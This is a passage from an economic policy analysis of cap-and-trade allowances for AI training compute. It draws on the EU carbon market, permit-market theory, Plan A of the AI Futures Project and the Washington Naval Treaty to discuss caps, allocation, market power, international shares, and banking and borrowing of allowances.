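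Barnett then worked out how many of the innovations would have fit under various compute limits. A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Training GPT-2 took on the order of 10^21 FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of an allowance. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. An allowance system would be much looser than the limits he considered, since it would probably exempt small-scale training altogether.

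But the compute needed is rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If this continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP. That is still only a tenth of an allowance, though Barnett thinks caps at 10^24 FLOP might slow progress. If the trend held until 2032, which is a bold extrapolation, the median innovation would take about 4 allowances. Under a cap of 44, developers would then have to choose between testing new methods and training models for sale.

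The study has gaps, most of which Barnett acknowledges. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers often test an innovation at larger scale later, so the real totals were higher. But researchers under a limit would use compute more sparingly, so they might have needed less. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that fits under a limit could account for much more or much less than half the total gain.

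One participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A says that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute, but doesn't show where the figure comes from. This doesn't necessarily contradict Barnett, because an improvement can take little compute to discover and still help mainly in very large training runs. If most improvements are like that, a falling cap would also reduce the efficiency gain, and caps of 67 and 44 would be stricter than necessary. Issuing more allowances on this basis would be risky, because if the claim is wrong, the authority will already have issued too many.

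### Plan A's cap on chips and robots

Plan A tries to control both the amount of hardware and progress in AI methods. It argues that governments probably can't stop the spread of algorithms, which are just information, so it would have companies publish their AI research. Companies would then gain less from racing to find better methods, and regulators would discourage or ban dangerous methods. The plan aims for most improvement in AI to come from larger training runs, which governments can see and limit.

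In the scenario, the participating countries confine AI-enabled industry to monitored special economic zones and let their total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and chips with the combined power of 5 billion H100s. Companies bid at auction for permits to build, which they may then trade freely. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

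The state pays out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend", which reaches 45,000 dollars in 2032. The figures are roughly consistent. Selling 80 million robot permits at that price would raise 16 trillion dollars, and paying 45,000 dollars to each of about 340 million Americans would cost 15.3 trillion. Growiec and colleagues consider the scheme equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. The public would share the proceeds, but a small group would still own the chips and robots.

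Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a different growth limit for Plan A. Summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, they write that nations cap growth at "one doubling per year" through compute cap-and-trade. The doubling probably refers to the economy, because they mention it next to a figure of about 85 percent for yearly economic growth. In a footnote to the plan, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year. The fourfold limit in the plan's text applies to hardware.

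Fourfold growth is about as fast as training compute grew before 2023, so Plan A is generous compared with the caps for A and B. At the chip speed used for A and B, 5 billion H100s running all year would perform about 6 million units of compute, although much of that would go to serving users. Plan A is meant to let AI make people much richer during the slowdown, and a tight cap would prevent that.

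They want some limit because the agreement might collapse. Kokotajlo says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that compute would keep building up while the agreement held. If countries then resumed racing, they might have ten or even a hundred times more compute than when they stopped, and AI would advance correspondingly faster. If the agreement breaks down, he therefore wants countries to destroy the data centres built since it was made.

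This danger would remain if the cap covered only training. Suppose A and B may use only 100 units of compute for training in year 1 but may buy as many chips as they like to run finished models. If the cap collapsed in year 3, they could switch all those chips to training immediately. An authority worried about collapse would need to limit hardware too, or at least plan for what happens to it.

Plan A initially leaves consumer hardware outside the cap, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If production of this hardware seemed likely to reach about twice current levels, governments might extend cap-and-trade to it, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that nobody can train AI on them, or cap only the chips without the new design. Companies would know in advance roughly when the rules might change.

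The most contested part of the plan is the attempt to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion expects regulators to be slow and distracted, and doubts that they could slow progress more than twofold. Even a twofold slowdown would change the schedule substantially. Methods would improve about 1.7-fold a year instead of threefold (half as many doublings), so the caps that let effective compute double each year would rise from 100 to 115 and then 133, instead of falling to 67 and then 44.

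Someone who worked on the scenario at Lightcone, which helped produce it, would prefer to let algorithms advance while heavily restricting the supply of compute. They think this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. They give no calculation, and the outcome depends on how much efficiency can improve when compute is scarce, which Barnett's study does not settle.

### Over-issue in the EU carbon market

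The European Union's carbon market issued too many allowances when it opened in 2005. Governments had no verified emissions data for most of the plants it covered and relied on estimates that turned out too high. The first verified figures, in spring 2006, showed that companies had received about 4 percent more allowances for 2005 than they needed. The price of an allowance, which had been about 30 euros, fell by more than half within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because companies couldn't carry these allowances over into the next trading period.

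The second period began in 2008, just before a deep recession cut industrial output and emissions. Companies also brought in many credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus had grown to about 2 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price was around 5 euros. This time companies could save their allowances, so the surplus didn't expire.

The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances. In 2015 it adopted a lasting rule, the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in January 2019. Each year the European Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation. If the number is above 833 million, the Commission holds back some allowances from upcoming auctions and puts them in the reserve. If the number is below 400 million, the Commission releases 100 million from the reserve. In the first years the Commission held back 24 percent of the number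 in circulation. About 1.65 billion allowances were in circulation at the end of 2018, so it held back about 397 million over the twelve months from September 2019. In 2023 the EU also began to cancel part of the reserve, starting with about 2.5 billion allowances.

The price rose from about 8 euros at the start of 2018 to about 25 euros at the end, before the reserve had taken in any allowances. Traders were probably responding to the rules they knew were coming, but a reform that year also tightened the cap for the 2020s, so the reserve doesn't explain the whole rise.

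A compute authority could copy the idea of a reserve, but it would need a trigger based on efficiency or on tests of what new models can do. When a government issues too many carbon allowances, companies have some left over and the price falls. But if training methods improve faster than expected, A and B can do more with each unit and may well want more units. They could use all 400 allowances in year 3, at a high price, while effective compute reached 3,600, and a reserve that responded only to unused allowances would not be triggered.

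A reserve of compute allowances would also have to act faster than the EU's reserve, which started operating more than three years after the decision to create it. If training methods improve threefold a year, they improve 27-fold in three years.

### Correcting a schedule after issue

The EU's reserve withholds allowances from future auctions and doesn't take back allowances companies already hold, so it works only while the authority still has allowances to sell. If the authority had issued all 700 allowances to A and B in 2027, it would have nothing to hold back. The simplest protection is to issue only part of each vintage early and the rest shortly before that vintage becomes usable.

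A cautious authority would issue in advance no more allowances than the smallest cap it might later want. If it aims for an effective compute of 400 in year 3 and thinks methods could improve 5.3-fold a year, it would issue 14 allowances, about 8 for A and 6 for B. If methods then improve only threefold a year, it can issue 30 more. Issuing extra allowances later is easy, although anyone who paid a high price for the early ones will lose money. But 14 allowances may be too few to give A and B much reason to support the limit, which is the main purpose of issuing early. The authority could instead issue 44 in 2027 and accept the risk that this is 30 too many.

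If the authority issues too many allowances, it can buy some back. Reducing the year 3 total from 400 to 44 would mean buying 356 allowances, which would cost about 3.6 billion dollars at the invented price used earlier of 10 million dollars each. The actual cost would be higher, because the price rises as allowances become scarce and the last sellers can hold out for more. Selling is voluntary, but the public would be paying developers for allowances they may have received for free. Developers would also receive this money because their own methods had improved faster than the authority expected.

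In 1986 New Zealand's government issued fishing quotas as fixed tonnages, so it had to buy quota back to reduce the catch. In 1990 it redefined each quota as a share of a total that it sets. Compute allowances could work the same way. A would own 60 percent of whatever the year 3 cap turned out to be, and the authority could cut the cap without buying anything back. But A wouldn't know whether its share would cover 240 units or 26, which would make it hard to plan a data centre, and an unexpected cut could damage trust in allowances for later years.

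A published formula would give holders more certainty than an open-ended share. The authority would announce a target for effective compute when it issues the allowances, and each allowance would shrink as methods improve:

units covered by one allowance = target effective compute ÷ (number of allowances × efficiency gain)

With 400 allowances for year 3, a target of 400 and a ninefold gain, each allowance covers 0.11 units. A's 240 allowances cover about 27 units and B's 160 cover about 18, which add up to the cap of 44, apart from rounding.

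Fixing the formula before issuing allowances would help, because governments are likely to bargain over any rules left open. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that countries would ban a training practice whenever enough powerful governments agreed it was unsafe, with no procedure for deciding beyond their bargaining power. The same problem would arise if governments had to negotiate the size of an allowance every year, and large developers would lobby each government.

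The efficiency gain is hard to measure. The authority could train a reference model to the same loss every year with the best methods it knows, and record how much compute this takes. But developers would then have a good reason to keep their best methods secret, since revealing them would shrink everyone's allowances, including their own. Measuring improvements that help only at large scale would also require a large reference model, and training it would use up compute that the cap is meant to restrict.

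The authority could make the formula more predictable by promising never to cut the cap by more than, say, one-third in a year. A one-third cut is just enough to hold the growth of effective compute to a doubling each year if methods improve threefold a year. If they improve 5.3-fold, effective compute will grow about 3.5-fold a year unless the authority buys allowances back or breaks its promise.

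## Who receives the allowances

After setting the caps, the authority still has to decide how to divide the allowances. At the invented price of 10 million dollars each, the 700 allowances for years 1 to 3 are worth 7 billion dollars. If the authority gives them away in 2027, it transfers that value three years before the limit takes effect, so A and B will probably lobby as hard over the sharing rule as over the caps.

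### Rules for sharing a cap

Under grandfathering, developers receive free allowances in proportion to their past compute use. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, describe this as the typical choice for natural resources such as fish and water. Established developers like it because they can carry on much as before. But it gives the most allowances to whoever trained most, which is odd in a system meant to restrain training, and it gives newcomers none. The base year, in which past use is measured, has to end before developers learn of the rule, or they will use more compute to win a larger share.

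The authority must also choose whether to allocate allowances by compute used or by chips owned. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A rule based on ownership would give the allowances for that compute to the companies that rent it out, some of which compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

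Under an output benchmark, each company receives free allowances in proportion to what it produces. In an auction, developers pay the state for allowances, as they do for building permits in Plan A. States that share a cap could also split it equally, in proportion to population, or by a negotiated ratio.

The table applies each rule to the year 1 cap of 100 units. In the last three rows, A is the only developer in its country, and B is the only one in a country with four times as many people.

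| Rule | A receives | B receives | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering on past training | 60 | 40 | Newcomers, and B if it is growing faster than A |
| Output benchmark, if B serves 55 percent of users | 45 | 55 | A |
| Auction | None free | None free | Both, since they pay about 1 billion dollars in total |
| Equal shares between states | 50 | 50 | A's government |
| Shares by population | 20 | 80 | A's government |
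| Negotiated ratio of 5 to 3 | 62.5 | 37.5 | B's government |

### Bornstein and Bedi's formula

Bornstein and Bedi want free allocation because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy allowances at home. They call this "AI leakage", after the carbon leakage that worries climate regulators. Each company would receive

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs to serve its users. The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. Some carbon markets base their benchmarks on the most efficient 10 percent of producers. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the authority can raise it to reward clean energy or to keep a company from leaving, and lower it to punish past violations or monopolistic behaviour.

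In an invented example, A performs 60 units of inference a year and B performs 40, and the benchmark is 5 gigawatt-hours per unit. A's equipment needs 6 gigawatt-hours per unit and B's needs 4. With a factor of 1, A receives 300 gigawatt-hours, enough for only 50 units. B receives 200 but needs only 160 for its 40 units, so it can sell the other 40. If A buys them, it can run almost 7 more units.

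Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies would use fewer operations. In their model, a company that performs x operations suffers a loss of x^(−k), where k is a positive constant, because its model is imperfect. It also pays a cost c per operation. It keeps adding operations until the last one reduces the loss by exactly what it costs, which gives

x = (k ÷ c)^(1/(k+1))

When allowances trade at a price p per operation, every operation costs c + p. A company that is short has to buy an allowance, and a company with allowances to spare gives up the chance to sell one. The result becomes

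x = (k ÷ (c + p))^(1/(k+1))

which is smaller whenever p is above zero. If k is 1 and c is 0.01, the company performs 10 operations without the scheme and about 7.1 if p is also 0.01. The number of allowances it received doesn't appear in the formula. With 10 allowances it sells 2.9, and with 5 it buys 2.1.

The proof assumes a positive price without deriving one from a cap. If two such companies receive 10 allowances each, both want to sell and neither wants to buy, so the price drops to zero and both go back to 10 operations. The price stays positive only if the authority issues fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use. The allocation formula doesn't ensure this, because allowances grow with output. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's two-year rolling average as a way to measure output. Under that average, an extra unit of use adds half a unit to a company's measured output in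 each of the next two years, so a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would get back every allowance it used. It would still gain by using less power per operation, which is the paper's main aim, but would have little reason to perform fewer operations.

Bornstein and Bedi cap inference and leave training free because they fear that a limit on all compute would be harsh and unrealistic and would damage research. Two parts of the scheme would have to change if a government applied it to training. Allowances counted in power would permit twice as much training once chips needed half the energy per operation, so the authority would have to count FLOP. It would also have to scale everyone's allowances to fit a fixed cap. Because the benchmark is the same for all developers, it then cancels out:

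A's share of the cap = (A's output × A's factor) ÷ (sum of output × factor for all developers)

If output means past training compute, allocating by output is grandfathering with a correction. A factor of 1.25 for B would change the split from 60/40 to about 55/45. The authority could measure output by number of users instead, but that would reward popular products and give nothing to a developer still working on its first model.

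### Who gets rich and who trains

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company's allocation affects its wealth but not how much compute it uses. This is an example of what Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call the independence property. Under certain conditions, the same users end up with the allowances no matter who receives them first, and they meet the cap at the lowest total cost.

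Suppose A's first unit of training in year 1 is worth 22 million dollars to it, and each further unit is worth 0.2 million less. B's units start at 18 million and fall at the same rate. When A has 60 units and B has 40, one more unit is worth 10 million to either of them, so neither gains from further trade. If the authority gives all 100 allowances to B, A buys 60 of them for 600 million dollars. If it divides them by population, A receives 20 and buys 40 more for 400 million. In an auction, A pays the state 600 million and B pays 400 million. In all three cases, A trains 60 units and B trains 40.

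Hahn and Stavins point out that this property is politically useful, because a government can set the cap and then let the legislature hand out allowances to win support without raising the cost of the programme. Issuing allowances in advance depends on this kind of coalition-building. But the property can fail if one company has market power, trading is expensive, companies don't minimise their costs, or allocations depend on later behaviour. They found support for the property in some existing systems but not in all.

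### When there are few sellers

Market power is the most serious of these problems for compute. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, the five largest US cloud and internet companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Google alone held about a quarter. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects regulation of the most advanced models to concern only 5 to 10 companies.

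Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, analysed a market in which one large company can influence the price and many small ones take it as given. If the large company is a seller, each extra permit it sells lowers the price of all the others. It therefore stops selling when

price − (permits sold × fall in price per extra permit) = value of the last permit it keeps

If B holds all 100 allowances and A takes the price as given, B sells 40 at 14 million dollars each instead of 60 at 10 million each. Its revenue falls from 600 million to 560 million dollars, but it keeps 20 more allowances, which are worth 160 million to it. B gains 120 million overall and A loses 200 million. Total training is still 100 units, so the cap holds, but B uses 20 units that would be worth more to A.

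A large buyer does the reverse and buys fewer allowances to keep the price down. If A faced many small holders who together valued training as B does, it would buy only 40, and the price would be 6 million. When A and B are the only traders, they have to bargain, presumably over a price between 6 and 14 million. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, finds that economic theory predicts poorly in this case. One common extension of Hahn's model implies that two large companies hardly trade when there are almost no small ones, even though both would gain from trading.

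Hahn also showed that market power disappears if the large company receives exactly the number of permits it would use in a competitive market. Grandfathering does this for A and B in year 1, because each gets what it needs and neither has to trade. This is an argument for grandfathering, but only while companies' needs resemble their past use.

The buyer may also be a competitor. If every unit that A trains costs B 6 million dollars in lost customers, B will sell only 30 allowances, at 16 million each. If the loss is 22 million or more per unit, B won't sell any, because A would pay at most 22 million for its first allowance. Montero doubts that commercial rivalry always reduces trade this much. A company that restricts its own output to raise prices also needs fewer permits, and in his numerical example the two effects cancel out.

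A rival state may refuse to sell allowances at any price. Montero notes that governments can make their companies act like one large trader, for example by taxing exports of permits. A government could also ban sales to a rival. The initial division of allowances would then be final, and under the population rule A would be left with 20 units however much it was willing to pay.

Experience from pollution markets is more encouraging. In the United States sulphur market, four companies received 43 percent of the permits for 1995 to 1999, and Montero reports that two studies found no sign of market power. But many other power plants held the rest, and the buyers were not military rivals of the sellers. In California, however, electricity generators held nearly a quarter of the permits for nitrogen oxides, and one study found that the generators used high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify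 higher bids in the electricity market.

Auctions only partly solve the problem. A large bidder can offer less than its true value, or stay away and buy more cheaply from the winners afterwards. Montero proposes refunding part of the price, so that each bidder's net payment equals the value that others lose because of its purchase. In the example, A would pay 250 million dollars instead of 600 million, and B would pay 240 million instead of 400 million. Each bidder then does best by bidding its true value, whatever the others do, but the state collects less than half as much. The method also assumes that bidders care only about their own allowances, so it could fail if B bids high to stop A from training.

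### Several vintages at once

If the authority grandfathers all three vintages in 2027, A receives 420 of the 700 allowances. By year 3, B may have the better research team and could make good use of 240 units. It holds only 160, so it has to buy 80 from A, its main competitor. These would cost $800 million at the competitive price, and A would probably charge more. If the authority issued allowances one year at a time, it could divide year 3's using more recent figures.

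Early vintages may also be cheap to buy up. If traders in 2027 see a one-in-five chance that the cap will take effect, an allowance that would be worth 10 million dollars in year 3 might sell for about 2 million. A rich developer could try to buy all 400 for 800 million, though the price would rise as it bought. A limit on holdings could prevent this, such as barring any holder with 60 percent of a vintage from buying more allowances. The authority would have to count the holdings of subsidiaries and close partners together.

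A large stock of permits is particularly useful to a seller. In another of Montero's examples, a large company and a group of small ones have identical costs and share a stock of permits that they can save. If the large company starts with the whole stock, the initial price is 55 percent higher than under competition and the total cost of compliance is 28 percent higher. If the small companies start with it, the large company's influence as a buyer raises the total cost by only 7 percent. A large seller can release its permits slowly, but a large buyer can't credibly threaten not to buy, because everyone knows it will need more permits later.

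### The United States and China

Estimates of each country's current share of AI compute depend on what the analyst counts. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the most advanced AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU less than 5 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent, measured by power consumption, and assumes that it will rise to 15 percent by 2031. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts by location and finds that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A treaty would have to specify whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia uses American or Malaysian allowances.

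The two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train the leading models in a database that the writer Dror Poleg has charted. The next table divides the 100 units of year 1 between them alone.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Current compute (75 to 15) | 83 | 17 |
| Negotiated ratio of 5 to 3 | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Population | 20 | 80 |

One objection to Plan A's cap on robots is that there is no Schelling point for dividing it among countries. A Schelling point is a solution that people settle on because it stands out, such as splitting a bill equally. China leads in robots, so the United States would reject a cap based on existing numbers. The positions are reversed for training compute, where the United States would want to use current shares and China would prefer an equal split or one based on population.

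In the AI Futures Project discussion, another critic objects more broadly that any way of settling disputes that suits one of the two countries will tend to be unacceptable to the other. One of the plan's authors replies that governments would have to handle disputes imperfectly, case by case, but that even this would be a significant improvement on the present. He adds that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal, which suggests that it might accept less than half of the allowances. But the critic doubts that China expects to fall behind, and the author concedes that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up.

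Advance issue makes this disagreement harder to avoid, because the two governments have to agree in 2027 on shares for 2032. If China expects to be much stronger by then, it will resist a split based on today's chips. They could agree on shares that change over time, with China receiving perhaps 20 percent of the cap in year 1, 25 percent in year 2 and 30 percent in year 3. Under caps of 100, 200 and 400 units, that would be 20, 50 and 120 units. The United States would then have to agree in advance to a decline in its share that it may not expect.

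### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival states have previously agreed on a ratio years in advance. In February 1922, five naval powers signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, usually called the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited capital ships (essentially battleships and battlecruisers).

| Country | Capital ships kept at first, in tons (rounded) | Ceiling for later replacements, in tons | Ratio |
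|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 526,000 | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 559,000 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 301,000 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 218,000 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 180,000 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The first column includes two ships that the United States was completing and two new ones that Britain could build. Apart from a few such exceptions, nobody could begin a new capital ship for ten years. After that, a country could replace a ship once it was 20 years old, and could start building the replacement up to three years before then. No replacement could exceed 35,000 tons. Tables set out the year in which each country could start replacements and which old ships it had to scrap, so in 1922 the British government already knew what it could start building in 1931. Countries couldn't trade these rights, and the treaty barred them from transferring warships to foreign navies.

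The 5:5:3 ratio wasn't an obvious compromise either. Japan wanted 70 percent of American strength, the US Navy wanted to allow it 50 percent, and they settled on 60 percent with the help of concessions on other issues. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted the ratio in exchange for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific, which would have left an advancing American fleet without strong forward bases. American code-breakers had also read Japanese cables about what Tokyo would accept. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, adds that Japan kept the new battleship *Mutsu* in a further exchange that let the Americans finish two ships and the British build two. The countries were evidently able to agree without a Schelling point, though they needed three months of negotiation and concessions to trade.

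The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked for several years. The countries scrapped ships as agreed and cut their naval budgets. But the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so they competed to build those instead, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them. A cap on training that did not limit inference might similarly shift competition to inference.

In 1930 the powers met in London and extended the limits to smaller ships in the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan obtained 69.75 percent of American strength in these ships overall but only a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The concession caused a bitter fight in Tokyo, and a gunman shot the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through. The parties also gave up their rights to start replacing capital ships from 1931 to 1936, which they had scheduled in 1922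 and which were just becoming usable.

By the mid-1930s Japan was demanding equality with Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

The battleship ratio lasted about 14 years, so a fixed division can survive for a while even if one side resents it. But battleships took years to build, so relative naval strength changed slowly. Relative strength in AI could change as much in three years as naval strength did in 14, and the pressure to renegotiate would then come sooner.

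### Allowances for newcomers

Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling spare allowances. But their formula gives no allowances to a company that has no output yet, because it multiplies output by an assistance factor. They also describe credit programmes, in which any company, including a new one, earns credits by staying below a standard level of emissions. These programmes don't limit total emissions.

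Under a fixed cap, the authority has to reserve some allowances for new entrants. For 2013 to 2020, the EU set aside 5 percent of its carbon allowances for them. The US sulphur programme auctioned a little under 3 percent of its permits each year, partly so that new power plants could buy some. A compute authority would probably need to reserve more, particularly for distant vintages, since nobody can tell in 2027 who will be competing in 2032. The next table shows an invented reserve of 10 percent of the cap in year 1, 20 percent in year 2 and 30 percent in year 3.

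| Units | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve for newcomers | 10 | 40 | 120 | 170 |
| Developer A | 54 | 96 | 168 | 318 |
| Developer B | 36 | 64 | 112 | 212 |

The size of a competitive training run matters more than the percentage. If a newcomer needs 30 units to train a competitive model, the reserve for year 1 is too small to be useful, while the reserve for year 3 could support four such companies. Giving many applicants 2 units each would look fair but produce no competitors. The authority would also have to check who owns the applicants, because A could otherwise apply through a new subsidiary.

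Deciding who controls the reserve is harder when the newcomers are states. The United States tried deciding alone in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Framework, which capped exports of computing power to a middle tier of countries, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes. The next administration withdrew the rule that May. Belfield instead proposes letting states import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. A treaty could apply the same test to the reserve and give allowances to any state that joins and accepts inspections. That would give states outside the agreement a reason to join, without requiring the United States and China to approve each applicant.

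The rules should also cover allowances that no newcomer claims. If A and B received them, both would profit whenever a newcomer's application failed, so they would have a reason to oppose every application. The authority could instead auction the unclaimed allowances shortly before they become usable, or cancel them to tighten the cap.

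## Saving allowances and using them early

Once A and B hold allowances for several years, they can exceed a single year's cap by saving allowances from earlier years (banking) or using allowances from later years early (borrowing). How many allowances they save depends mainly on what they expect allowances to cost later.

### Why the price should rise with interest

Suppose A has a spare allowance in year 1. P1 is the price that year, P2 is the price A expects in year 2, and r is the yearly rate of interest. A can sell now and lend out the money, or save the allowance and sell it a year later. By year 2 it will have

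P1 × (1 + r) if it sells now, or P2 if it saves

If saving pays more, holders save more allowances, which raises the price in year 1 and lowers it in year 2. If selling pays more, they sell. They stop changing their plans when

P2 = P1 × (1 + r)

While anyone is saving allowances, traders should expect the price to rise at the rate of interest. *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005) traces this argument to Harold Hotelling's 1931 theory of nonrenewable resources. A saved allowance is like oil in the ground because its owner can use it only once and has to decide when.

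Economists extended the argument to permits in the 1990s, and *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2015) surveys their work. Cronshaw and Kruse proved in 1996 that if companies may save permits but not borrow them, the price rises no faster than the rate of interest. *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing* (Rubin, 1996) also covers borrowing. The price rises at exactly the rate of interest if companies can borrow freely, but it may rise more slowly if they can't, because nobody can bring next year's permits forward to profit from the slower rise.

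*The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV* (Schennach, 1998) explains that holders start saving allowances when the price would otherwise rise faster than interest. The earlier example, in which A's first unit in year 1 is worth 22 million dollars and B's is worth 18 million, shows how much the schedule of caps matters. Suppose every unit is worth 10 million dollars more in year 2 and the interest rate is 10 percent.

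| Caps in years 1 and 2 | Prices if nobody saves or borrows, in millions | What the developers would like to do | Prices if they can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 10, then 20 | Save about 43 units | 14.3, then 15.7 |
| 100 and 200 | 10, then 10 | Borrow about 5 units | 9.5, then 10.5 |

With a flat cap, A and B save almost half of their year 1 allowances. When the cap doubles, they would rather borrow.

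Schennach also found that the total number of allowances matters, but not when they are issued, as long as companies always hold at least as many as they want to use. If A and B are already saving and the authority gives them some allowances a year earlier, they will save those too.

The interest rate that holders use to decide how many allowances to save includes a premium for risk. Ellerman and Montero found no significant connection between monthly returns on sulphur dioxide allowances and on American shares from 1994 to 2003, so they used a nearly risk-free rate. Compute allowances, however, would probably be worth most during an AI boom, when technology shares are also high, so investors would want a higher return for holding them and would save fewer.

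### How training compute differs from carbon

Unlike a carbon allowance, which always covers one ton of carbon dioxide, a compute allowance can become more useful when saved. If training methods improve threefold a year, a unit of compute saved from year 1 to year 3 does the work of nine year-1 units. If A and B use their 700 units on schedule, they get 4,300 units of effective compute over the three years (100 + 200 × 3 + 400 × 9). If they save everything until year 3, they get 6,300 (700 × 9).

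It doesn't follow that better methods make developers save more. In Schennach's model, companies that expect cheaper ways to cut pollution save less, because they will need fewer allowances later. For compute, the effect depends on how quickly extra capability loses value. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute is worth the same amount to A. Then

value to A = k × log(efficiency × units) = k × log(efficiency) + k × log(units)

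where k is a positive constant. The first term is the same however many units A uses, so better methods don't change what one more unit is worth to it. A would have no extra reason to save, but anything it did save would still produce more capability than the authority had planned for.

Competition usually favours using allowances now. A power company that saves an allowance gives up only the interest on its price, but a developer that saves while its rival trains may lose customers for good. If using a unit in year 1 earns developer A 10 million dollars directly and another 3 million from customers it would otherwise lose to its rival B, A will save the unit only if it expects the unit to be worth at least 14.3 million in year 2. But if A believes that one very large run in year 3 will decide who leads the market, it has to worry that B is saving for such a run. Both might then build up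 allowances because neither wants to be the only one without them.

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so the damage depends much more on total emissions than on when they occur. With training compute, the size of a single run also matters, because a model trained with 420 units may have dangerous abilities that seven models of 60 units lack. This makes compute more like the pollutants that Kling and Rubin (1997) considered in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, whose damage depends on how much companies emit at the time. If companies can freely save and borrow permits for such pollutants, they emit at the wrong times even if total emissions are right, and Kling and Rubin suggest that the result could be worse than no regulation.

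According to Hasegawa and Salant, Yates and Cronshaw concluded in a 2001 paper that, under certain conditions, a regulator should let companies move permits between years only if the harm from each additional unit rises more slowly than the cost of avoiding it. For training compute, the answer depends on how steeply risk grows with scale. Someone who thinks it grows gradually can accept banking for its lower costs, but anyone who fears a sudden jump in ability above some size of training run should oppose banking or at least limit it tightly.

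### How large a stockpile could become

The next table gives the extreme cases for four schedules. In the top row, the caps fall by a third each year, which lets effective compute double if methods improve threefold.

| Caps for years 1, 2 and 3 | Everyone saves everything until year 3 | Everyone borrows everything for year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 67, 44 | 211 units, 4.75 times the year 3 cap | 211 units, 2.1 times the year 1 cap |
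| 100, 100, 100 | 300 units, 3 times the cap | 300 units, 3 times the cap |
| 100, 200, 400 | 700 units, 1.75 times the cap | 700 units, 7 times the cap |
| 100, 400, 1,600 | 2,100 units, 1.3 times the cap | 2,100 units, 21 times the cap |

When caps grow quickly, borrowing is the larger danger, because most of the allowances belong to later years. If the cap doubles every year, the allowances saved from all earlier years add up to less than the current cap, so saving can never raise one year's training to more than twice that year's cap, even after decades. With a flat cap, saving can raise it to ten times the cap after ten years. Saving is therefore the larger danger under flat or falling caps. In the three-year flat schedule, saving and borrowing give the same ratio of one year's training to that year's cap, but the saved units do nine times as much work as the borrowed ones.

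The ratios also translate into time ahead of schedule. Under the caps of 100, 200 and 400, effective compute grows sixfold a year, so using 1.75 times the planned amount in year 3 puts developers less than four months ahead. Under the falling caps, effective compute only doubles each year, so using 4.75 times the planned amount puts them more than two years ahead. Under the rising caps, borrowing all 700 units in year 1 puts them about 13 months ahead. They would then have no allowances for years 2 and 3 and would press the authority to forgive the debt.

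Permit programmes treat borrowing much more strictly than saving. According to a table from Holland and Moore, reproduced by Hasegawa and Salant, the US sulphur dioxide programme allowed unlimited saving and no borrowing. The EU let companies borrow from the next year's allowances. The Waxman-Markey bill, a US climate proposal that never became law, would have allowed interest-free borrowing from the next year and charged interest on allowances borrowed from two to five years ahead. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its limit by one ton lost 1.3 tons of its next allocation.

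Charging interest on borrowed compute would not help much. If A and B borrowed 100 units from year 2 at the Kyoto rate, they would have only 70 left for that year, but they would still have used twice the permitted compute in year 1. An authority with growing caps should probably forbid borrowing.

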